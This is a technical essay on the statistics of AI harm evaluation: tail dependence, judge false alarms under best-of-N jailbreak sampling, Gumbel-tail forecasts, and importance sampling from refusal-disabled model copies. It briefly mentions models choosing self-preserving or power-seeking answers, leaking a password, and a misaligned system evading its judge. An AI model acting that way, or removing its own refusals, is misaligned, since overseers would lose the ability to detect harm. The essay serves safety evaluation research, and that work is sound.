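A high correlation between a classifier's scores and human ratings guarantees little about the extremes, though evaluators often use it to justify the classifier. Statisticians measure how closely two variables are related at the extremes with the tail dependence coefficient χ. Among the top share p of outputs by score, some fraction are also in the top share p by harm, and χ is the limit of that fraction as p approaches zero.

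If score and harm are jointly normal, χ is zero for every correlation below 1. Statisticians call such variables asymptotically independent. The decline towards zero is slow, as the table shows.

| Selected outputs | Also in the top by harm, correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 47% | 69% |
| Top 1% | 27% | 54% |
| Top 0.1% | 16% | 44% |
| Top 0.01% | 10% | 36% |
| Top millionth | 4% | 26% |

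The correlation between score and harm is roughly 0.7 when harm and the classifier's error vary equally. A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a harm classifier, but about three quarters of the outputs in the top millionth by score would still not be in the top millionth by harm.

The score is still useful despite asymptotic independence. At a correlation of 0.7, an output in the top millionth by score is nearly 40,000 times as likely as a random output to be in the top millionth by harm. It therefore makes sense to start with the highest scores when searching for harmful outputs to read, but the highest-scoring outputs can't substitute for the harmful ones in a count.

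Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, judge classifiers by a stricter measure, the share of errors among cases where an extreme event occurs or the classifier predicts one. When predictions and events are equally common, this share is 1 − χ/(2 − χ) in the limit, so it is 1 for every asymptotically independent classifier. It is also 1 for a classifier that never predicts an extreme event, and it approaches 1 for one that always does as events become rarer. With the fractions in the table in place of χ, a correlation of 0.9 gives an error share of 63% for the top 1% and 85% for the top millionth.

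Legrand and colleagues, whose examples include river levels, consider an outcome made up of a part that the data can predict plus independent noise. They show that if the noise has the heavier tail, no classifier of the kind they study does better in the limit than the two naive ones, even if it knows the predictable part exactly. If severe harm depends mostly on things outside the text, such as who reads it and what they do next, even a classifier that assessed the text perfectly would have the same problem. Legrand and colleagues developed a finer measure that can still rank asymptotically independent classifiers, since discarding them all would often leave nothing to use.

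Selection also weakens the correlation among the outputs that remain, because their scores differ so little from each other. Within the top 1% by score, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.54 and one of 0.7 falls to 0.29. This may partly explain the weak correlations that Welbl and colleagues found among the highest Perspective scores, in addition to the effects of detoxification.

### False alarms under repeated sampling

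Some safety tests sample a model many times on the same harmful request and count the attack as successful if a judge flags any response. This is a simple case of selecting for high scores, because one flagged response decides the result even if thousands of others are not flagged.

If a model is perfectly safe and the judge has a false-positive rate φ of 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − φ)^N. For 10,000 tries, this chance is above 99.99%, and about ten false alarms are expected. A test with enough tries per request would make it look as if attackers can break this model on practically every request.

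False-positive rates differ between requests because some topics produce more borderline text than others. This variation slows the rise but doesn't stop it. In the last column of the table, the rate still averages 0.001 but varies between requests according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with α = 0.5 and β = 499.5.

| Tries per request | Requests with a false alarm, same rate for all | Rate varies between requests |
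|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 42% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 78% |

The last column follows the scaling law that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived for the success of real attacks. They assume that each request has its own probability of success per try and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once is then approximately

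1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The parameter α controls how quickly success rises with more tries. It depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, because those are the requests that hold out longest.

To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues try each request n times, estimate α from the number of successes per request, and extend the observed success rate:

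success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed.

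This improves forecasting, but the study treats a response as a success when the judge flags it, so both the forecasts and the results that confirmed them count flagged responses. The law would fit the perfectly safe model in the table just as well, but it would then accurately predict false alarms. When the model does produce harmful responses, the fitted α reflects both the harmful responses that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

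Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a combination of attack, model and judge. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. They also note that a judge's verdict on the same response can vary when it grades repeatedly, which has much the same effect as sampling new responses from the model. For example, a harmless response that passes the first 49 gradings may be flagged on the fiftieth.

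Small false-positive rates matter most for requests the model rarely complies with. If a model truly complies with a request once in 10 tries, a false-positive rate of 0.001 hardly affects the result. If it complies once in 100,000 tries, the same rate makes the request look about 100 times as vulnerable as it is. The forecast for large N depends heavily on these resistant requests, because the others have already counted as successes by then.

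Many tests stop at the first flagged response. If that response is a false alarm, the test has not found a harmful response, but further tries might still find one.

### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) examined how often such flags are right. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They graded 2,370 of these themselves on their five-level scale and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases.

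*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of its dataset and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts correspond to 22% and 78%. The percentages were probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls from grade 1 to grade 5. If each grade has fewer responses than the one before, the harmless grades, 1 and 2, must hold at least two fifths of the total, which rules out 22%. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the flagged responses were false alarms. The paper also calls the dataset relatively balanced, which fits neither version.

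Even the corrected figure does not measure StrongREJECT's false-alarm share in ordinary use. The sample was designed to include at least 105 responses for every combination of attack and model, so the figure depends on that sampling as well as on the judge.

They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the cut-off did not help. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

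Selection partly explains why these error rates are so much higher than those in other studies, such as the false-positive rate of 2.3% that Timm and colleagues measured. Most responses in a jailbreak test are plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all of them. The other judges had to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones that a similar judge had already misclassified. Their near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to flagged responses, and their accuracy on all responses would be much higher. The near-chance figure is the relevant one for anyone using one judge to confirm another's highest scores.

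Combining judges offers less help than one might hope. If m judges have equally large errors and any two of them have an error correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

σ_E² · (r + (1 − r)/m).

When judges' errors are independent (correlation r = 0), the variance of their average error approaches zero as the panel grows, but when r = 0.5, adding judges can at most halve the variance of a single judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found clear signs of shared errors. On responses where exactly one of the other judges was right, the remaining judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

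The researchers also corrected the attacks' success rates by multiplying each by the judge's precision for that attack, the share of flagged responses that people called harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected success rate had the lowest corrected one. That attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so the judge has far more chances to raise a false alarm than it does with an attack that makes only a few.

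Multiplying by precision is reasonable for a test that stops at the first flagged response, since precision is then the chance that this response is harmful. It doesn't give the chance that the model would produce a harmful response somewhere in all N tries. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, 13 would be enough to include a harmful one with 95% probability. But flagged responses to the same request are not independent. If the model always refuses a request in substance, every flagged response to it will be a false alarm, so someone still has to read the responses however many the evaluator collects.

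The audit covers only flagged responses, and StrongREJECT may have missed many harmful ones. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changing the style of responses, without changing how harmful they are, can raise the share of harmful responses that a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. Correcting for precision can only lower a success rate, so it cannot make up for such misses.

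## Does forecasting the probability of a harmful output avoid the problem?

Forecasting the probability avoids part of the problem. For each prompt, an evaluator can estimate the probability that the model will respond with one particular harmful behaviour, called the prompt's elicitation probability, instead of scoring outputs for harm. Fitting a tail to these probabilities removes the artificial ceiling that distorts harm scores. But the evaluator still needs a rule for deciding which outputs show the behaviour, and the rule's errors carry over into the forecast.

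### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues introduced this approach. They call it the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that the maxima of many kinds of data approach. It has five steps:

1. Collect some test prompts, say 1,000, and calculate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all prompts that score higher. With 1,000 prompts, these shares run from about one in 100 to one in 1,000.
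4. Fit a straight line through the ten points by least squares: log S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line is the exponential tail (ξ = 0) again, but across prompts instead of outputs. It implies that the magnitude of log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method then predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

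| Share of prompts | Elicitation score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The worst prompt in the test would produce the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast for a billion prompts includes one that would produce it nearly half the time.

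The transform avoids the ceiling at 1 because ψ grows without limit as p approaches 1. Near 1, ψ is almost equal to the logit, and both are about 4.60 at p = 0.99. Any real value of ψ converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so the method can't forecast one outside that range. Near 0, the double logarithm compresses differences much more than the logit does. One in a million and one in a trillion are 13.8 apart as logits but only 0.69 apart as elicitation scores.

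The main advantage of an elicitation probability is that its ceiling is a true maximum, reached when a prompt draws the behaviour every time. A harm score, by contrast, stops rising near 1 however much worse the texts get. The transform is a lesser advantage, because the logit would also remove the ceiling.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts about each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 in some tests. They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal curve to all the elicitation scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was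 off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one match if each of n prompts gets one answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The Gumbel-tail method came within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

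The direction of the errors also favours the method, which underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the tendency to overestimate to the usual way of assigning shares to the ten highest scores, which makes the line climb too fast on average.

However, they found the opposite error on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they picked to show a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60.

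A likely reason is that real prompts come in many kinds, and a small test misses the rare ones. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works on the model, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the line describes only the other prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts about a topic from the same instructions, which probably made them more uniform than the prompts the public writes.

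### A sentence that stands in for harm

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or word, so the errors above concern those probabilities. For each topic, they wrote one sentence containing the dangerous information. For chlorine gas, the sentence names two household products to mix, and the keyword, its most informative word, is "bleach". A model's probability of producing a given sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model.

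The sentence misses nearly all harmful answers. Jones and colleagues point out that swapping the two products produces a different sentence with the same information, which the measurement ignores. The elicitation probability of the sentence is really a product:

P(sentence) = P(harmful answer) · P(this wording, given a harmful answer).

Prompts with an extreme value on the left side tend to have high values for both factors on the right. An evaluator who fits a line to the ten highest values is therefore partly selecting prompts that favour the chosen wording, much as selecting outputs for high harm scores also selects for the classifier's errors.

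The keyword probability has a different weakness. Jones and colleagues calculated it assuming the model had already written the sentence up to the keyword. It therefore measures the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply, which many products don't allow. The second row of the table above is based on these probabilities.

A smaller test came closer to measuring harm. For 10,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers each from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where few prompts had produced a match, and counted the answers that contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average absolute log error of 0.172, a factor of 1.5, according to the main text, though the appendix gives 0.12. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave a log error of 0.47, a factor of three.

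The error is much smaller than 1.7 partly because the test was easier. The probabilities were large enough to show up in a few hundred samples, and the forecasts covered no more than 10,000 prompts. Sampling noise may also have reduced the error. If 1,000 prompts all had an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and each was estimated from 100 answers, the highest estimate would usually be 5% or 6%. The same noise raised the highest values in the larger set used as the ground truth, so a forecast could match those inflated values even if the true probabilities were lower.

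A keyword search works like a harm classifier that can only return 0 or 1. A search for "bleach" flags a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners, but passes a dangerous recipe that doesn't mention bleach. Some of the 19 keywords, including "red", "flow" and "carbon", are everyday words that can appear in harmless answers.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under different system prompts. These forecasts need no stand-in because the quantity of interest is the model's probability of choosing that answer. The average log error for the highest probability was only 0.06. But they caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

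Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much a convenient stand-in can miss. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and the elicitation probability covered only the first token of its reply. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, it leaked the password in 388. In 170 of those, the leak came after the first token.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

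An evaluator who wants to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, however the model words it, has to sample answers and judge them. When harmful answers are rare, this takes an enormous number of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. The copy gives harmful answers often. Each answer then receives a weight, which corrects for how much likelier the copy is to write it than the original:

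estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · P_original(x) / P_copy(x).

The sum runs over k answers x from the copy, and h(x) is 1 if a judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000 in the sum.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no flagged answer. It therefore supports the method only down to roughly one in 10,000, but some of the published estimates are far lower.

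The probabilities were also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. One request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For one of the rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times as high.

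### The judge these estimates take for granted

Angell and colleagues also sampled the models directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of the 313 requests with at least one flagged answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% when each request was tried 10,000 times. With so many tries, a very small false-positive rate could cause a rise this large by itself. The table shows the false-positive rate that would be enough to cause it if the model never gave a harmful answer and the judge erred equally often on every request.

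| Model | Requests with a flagged answer after 10,000 tries | False-positive rate that would explain them all |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

Other researchers measured false-positive rates between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 9 for recent judges, but they used answers to jailbreaks, which are harder to judge than the plain refusals that make up most of the answers here. The last row suggests that the rate is much lower here. If the judge had wrongly flagged many more than one in 51,000 of Olmo's answers to a typical request, more than 17.9% of the requests would have had a flag.

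At the same rate, false alarms would explain about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, and most of the rise from 1.6% would be real. But the rate may not be the same, because the two models write different answers. Llama may more often begin to comply and then give no useful information, and a judge can misclassify that sort of answer. Angell and colleagues print one of Llama's flagged answers, to a request about fake identity documents. It first offers general information on how such documents are produced, then warns that making them is illegal in many jurisdictions, and introduces the general steps as being for educational purposes. The judge gave it 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful. Without human labels for a sample of the flagged answers, it is hard to tell how much of the 74% is harmful.

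Importance sampling estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer, so the estimate still includes the judge's errors. Like a whole model's flagged rate, this probability can't be lower than the judge's false-positive rate unless the judge flags harmless answers at a higher rate than harmful ones. If Phi-4's estimate of 5 in a trillion is right, the judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion of its harmless answers to that request. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 600 billion harmless answers without a flag.

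More probably, the estimate omits the false alarms. The unsafe copy seldom writes ordinary refusals, so 1,000 of its answers may not include the rare refusal that the judge would wrongly flag. The estimate could then be closer to the true probability of harm than the flagged rate is, but only if the copy's harmful answers resemble the ones the original would give. The estimate also misses any harmful answer that the copy never writes.

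Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges can make mistakes, which could introduce error into their estimates. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that a judge fails to detect. They hope for better judges, but note that these would cost more to run, which would make methods that need fewer samples more valuable.

### Cheaper estimates in 2026

Later work has reduced the number of samples further without changing the role of the judge. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a copy whose refusals have been disabled. At each token, they mix the two models' raw values in a chosen proportion and sample from the result. They measure how often blends with a large share of the unsafe copy comply with a request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original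 model's share rises, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the blending method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measured how well the method ranks requests and did not check how accurate its estimated probabilities are. The straight line is an empirical pattern, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

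The correct answers in this test also came from a judge, GPT-5.4-mini. A request was counted as one the model complies with if the judge flagged even one of 100,000 responses to it. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 100,000 on average, 63% of the requests that the model always refuses would be counted as ones it complies with.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe copy of the model. The method pauses the model at intervals while it writes many answers at once. It sorts the unfinished answers into groups, duplicates those in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. With 1,024 samples per run, the average estimates for three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B were off by 14%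 to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

Those requests led to flagged answers between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, which isn't very rare. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions of the method needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling. The average estimate over 40 runs was close to the true probability, but the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was larger than that probability.

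Liu and colleagues also show that the harm cut-off still matters. Lowering it from 5 to 3 on their toxicity classifier's scale raised the probability of a toxic story from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Their method can reuse the same answers for a new cut-off, and three of its four versions gave estimates within about 2% of the correct value. Angell and colleagues' method, whose samples were targeted at the original cut-off, gave an estimate 58% too low. An evaluator who can't justify a single cut-off could use the weighted ensemble to report results for several with little extra work.

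### Behaviours that need no judge

Some researchers avoid using a judge by studying behaviour that a computer can measure exactly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula. The paper's lay summary reports that 8 million generations were enough to study outputs with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. An estimate that low makes sense here because the formula's value defines the event and is always the same for a given text.

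In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied an even simpler event, in which a model's most likely next token is one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for this problem at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for suitable prompts often found none and so gave an estimate of zero. Among the rest, Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. But an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more, as they usually would for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

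Length is also easy to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. The method needs only the models' responses, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it can take as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into tokens, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

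These studies show that the sampling methods can estimate very low probabilities when the event is exactly defined, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice.

### Which assumptions remain

A forecast based on harm scores assumes that the top scores follow a curve, that the curve continues beyond the data, and that a high score means harm. Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble need no curve for a single prompt, because they estimate the probability of the event directly. Pernice and Aranguri's method does need a curve, although it runs from an unsafe model to a safe one.

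A deployed model receives many different prompts, and forecasting for all of them again requires a curve. Angell and colleagues tried forecasting without one. They used the elicitation probabilities of a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of their requests to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request could be in both groups. Without a curve, the method also can't predict a value higher than the highest in its sample. Going from thousands of prompts to a billion still requires something like the Gumbel-tail line, and the WildChat results show how that line can fail.

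Forecasting the probability of a harmful output partly relaxes the assumption that a high score means harm, because the evaluator needs only a correct yes or no for each output. The score doesn't have to keep rising with severity, so saturation is no longer a problem. However, a mildly harmful answer counts as much as a catastrophic one.

The judge's yes-or-no verdict also has to be right almost every time. Suppose an evaluator feeds judge-based estimates into the Gumbel-tail method, as Angell and colleagues suggest, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. With enough samples, prompts with true elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion will both appear to have a probability of about one in 10,000. If the judge's error rate varies between prompts, the ten highest values for a very safe model will come from the prompts where the judge most often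 flags harmless answers, and the line fitted to those values will extrapolate the judge's errors.

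## How far can human labels correct the highest scores?

Human labels can correct the highest scores well, because a few hundred labels are enough to show how many high-scoring outputs are false alarms. Labels are much less useful for ruling out harm among low-scoring outputs, which are so numerous that even a tiny harm rate means many harmful outputs.

### Labelling by score

In stratified labelling, an evaluator divides the outputs into groups, or strata, by score, and people label a random sample from each. The evaluator then weights each stratum by its true share of the outputs:

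harm rate = Σ w_k · p_k

Here w_k is the share of all outputs that fall in stratum k, and p_k is the share of that stratum's labelled outputs that people call harmful. The classifier has scored every output, so the evaluator knows each w_k and can label many outputs from the highest-scoring strata without overestimating the total.

To measure a stratum's harm rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

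n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

labels. This number is largest at p = 0.5, where a margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 labels. It hardly depends on the size of the stratum, so 385 labels are about as informative for a billion outputs as for ten thousand.

In the earlier calibration example, the top 0.1% of outputs had a mean score of 0.97, but only 40% of them were harmful. Using the scores alone, an evaluator would predict 970 harmful outputs in this stratum for every million outputs overall. With 385 human labels from the stratum, the evaluator would get an interval of roughly 350 to 450 harmful outputs.

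The correction is even larger when harm is rare. For example, the classifier that flags 1,009 outputs per million catches 9 harmful ones. A sample of 385 flagged outputs would contain about three harmful ones, giving a 95% interval of about 2 to 23 harmful outputs per million. That range is wide, but it rules out most of the 1,009 being harmful.

### The low-scoring 99.9%

The same classifier leaves 99.9% of the outputs unflagged. If people label 1,000 of these and find no harm, the upper bound on their rate of harm is 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 3,000 harmful outputs per million. To show that harm is rarer than one in 100,000, or 10 per million, a developer would need people to label about 300,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm in any of them.

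Dividing the outputs more finely shows where the uncertainty comes from. The table assumes that people label 1,000 outputs in each stratum and find none of them harmful.

| Stratum, by score | Share of outputs | Upper bound, harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1% | 3 |
| Next | 0.9% | 27 |
| Next | 9% | 270 |
| Bottom | 90% | 2,700 |

If the evaluator assumes that the harm rate never rises as scores fall, all 4,000 clean labels count as evidence about the bottom stratum, and its bound drops to 675 per million. But calm instructions for making a poison get low toxicity scores, and such outputs could violate this assumption.

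Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of labels among strata in proportion to w_k · √(p_k(1 − p_k)), each stratum's share of the outputs times the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, the flagged outputs include 9 of every 10 harmful ones, yet the rule assigns 91% of the labels to the unflagged outputs. An evaluator who uses nearly all the labels on the highest-scoring outputs will learn a lot about false alarms but very little about the total number of harmful outputs.

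Labels on this scale also have to be almost free of mistakes. If people wrongly call one harmless output in 1,000 harmful, then 300,000 labels will include about 300 mistakes, which alone would give an estimated harm rate of about 1,000 per million. Rereading those 300 outputs takes little work.

Pinterest's system does without fixed strata. Dobi and colleagues draw each item with a probability proportional to

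views × (score^γ + ε),

and divide by that probability when they estimate the total. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. For three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

Favouring high scores too strongly when choosing items to label widens the confidence interval. In a simulation with violations in 0.5% of items and 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because low-scoring violations were very rarely sampled but got a very large weight when they were.

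Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at recognising violations. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimates were still right on average. This is an advantage over a tail fit, where a worse classifier produces a wrong forecast with no warning.

### Recalibrating the scores

Strata give one harm rate for each range of scores. To get a probability of harm for every individual score, the curve g(s) from the discussion of cut-offs, an evaluator can use Platt scaling. This is a logistic regression on the labelled sample:

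g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b))),

where a and b are the values that best match the labels. Some versions use the logit of the score in place of s. Temperature scaling can only stretch or shrink the logits, but Platt scaling can also shift them, so it can turn a score of 0.97 into a probability of 0.40.

The evaluator can label extra outputs from the top of the score range without distorting the calibration curve, as long as they choose randomly among outputs with similar scores. Wu and Resnick tested this on simulated data in which 20% of the items were positive. Averaging the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave an estimate of 39.7%. After Platt scaling with up to 200 labels from each tenth of the scale, the estimate was 20.4%.

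Platt scaling can be wrong at the highest scores because it assumes a particular shape for the curve. In the earlier example where g levels off at 0.6, the harm rate was 0.2 for scores between 0.5 and 0.7 and 0.5 for scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose an evaluator has labels only for scores up to 0.9 and fits a Platt curve through those two rates at the middle of each range. At a score of 0.95, the curve gives a harm probability of 0.74 if its input is the score and 0.90 if its input is the logit of the score. The correct probability is 0.6, but the evaluator would need labels for scores above 0.9 to find that out.

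### Carrying the curve to new data

In their study of news comments, Wu and Resnick had to use labels from August 2021 for the whole of 2022, so the labels were older than the data. They had about 1,150 labelled comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowdworkers judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. The researchers then fitted a separate Platt curve for each platform.

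Uncorrected Perspective scores overstated toxicity by a wide margin on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Crowdworkers judged fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 to be toxic. The relationship between score and toxicity also differed between platforms, and a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score.

In May 2022 Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick ran the new version on the same labelled comments and fitted new curves, and the corrected estimates changed little. So a laboratory that has human labels for its old outputs can use them to calibrate whatever replaces Perspective.

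The estimates depended heavily on whether the researchers assumed a stable curve or stable score distributions for toxic and harmless comments, the two assumptions from the discussion of cut-offs. Both are reasonable, but for late 2022 the estimates put Twitter's toxicity above Reddit's if the curve was assumed stable, and below it if the distributions were assumed stable. The sampling error was small by comparison, so more labels from 2021 would not have settled which platform was more toxic.

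In one simulation, the true share of positives rose from 20% to 60% while each class kept its distribution of scores. An analyst who wrongly assumed a stable curve would have estimated 52.6% with a strong classifier and 23.9% with a weak one. In another simulation, the curve was stable and the true share was 33.4%, but an analyst who wrongly assumed that each class kept its distribution of scores would have estimated 98.0% with a weak classifier.

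Wu and Resnick suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier. If one assumption leads to similar estimates with both classifiers and the other doesn't, the first is more believable. Fresh labels from the new data would be a more direct check and would also show which properties had stayed the same.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, uses fresh labels from the model under test. A judge grades all the outputs, people label a small random sample, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average by its average error on that sample:

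estimate = (judge's flagged rate on all outputs) − (average of judge's label minus human label).

If the judge flags 12% of all the outputs, but flags 3 percentage points more of the sample than the human labellers do, the estimate is 9%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples it is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts the judge's flagged rate using its error rates. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

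PPI needs far fewer human labels than a plain random sample when harm is common, but this advantage disappears when harm is rare. If 30% of outputs are harmful and the judge errs on 10% of both harmful and harmless outputs, PPI needs fewer than half as many labels. The table returns to the earlier example, where one output in 100,000 is harmful and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. It uses the published variance formulas to show how many human labels would bring the standard error down to one in 100,000, which is as large as the harm rate itself.

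| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 12 million |
| PPI | 10 million |
| Random sample, no judge | 100,000 |
| PPI++ | 99,000 |
| Stratified by flag, Neyman allocation | 12,000 |

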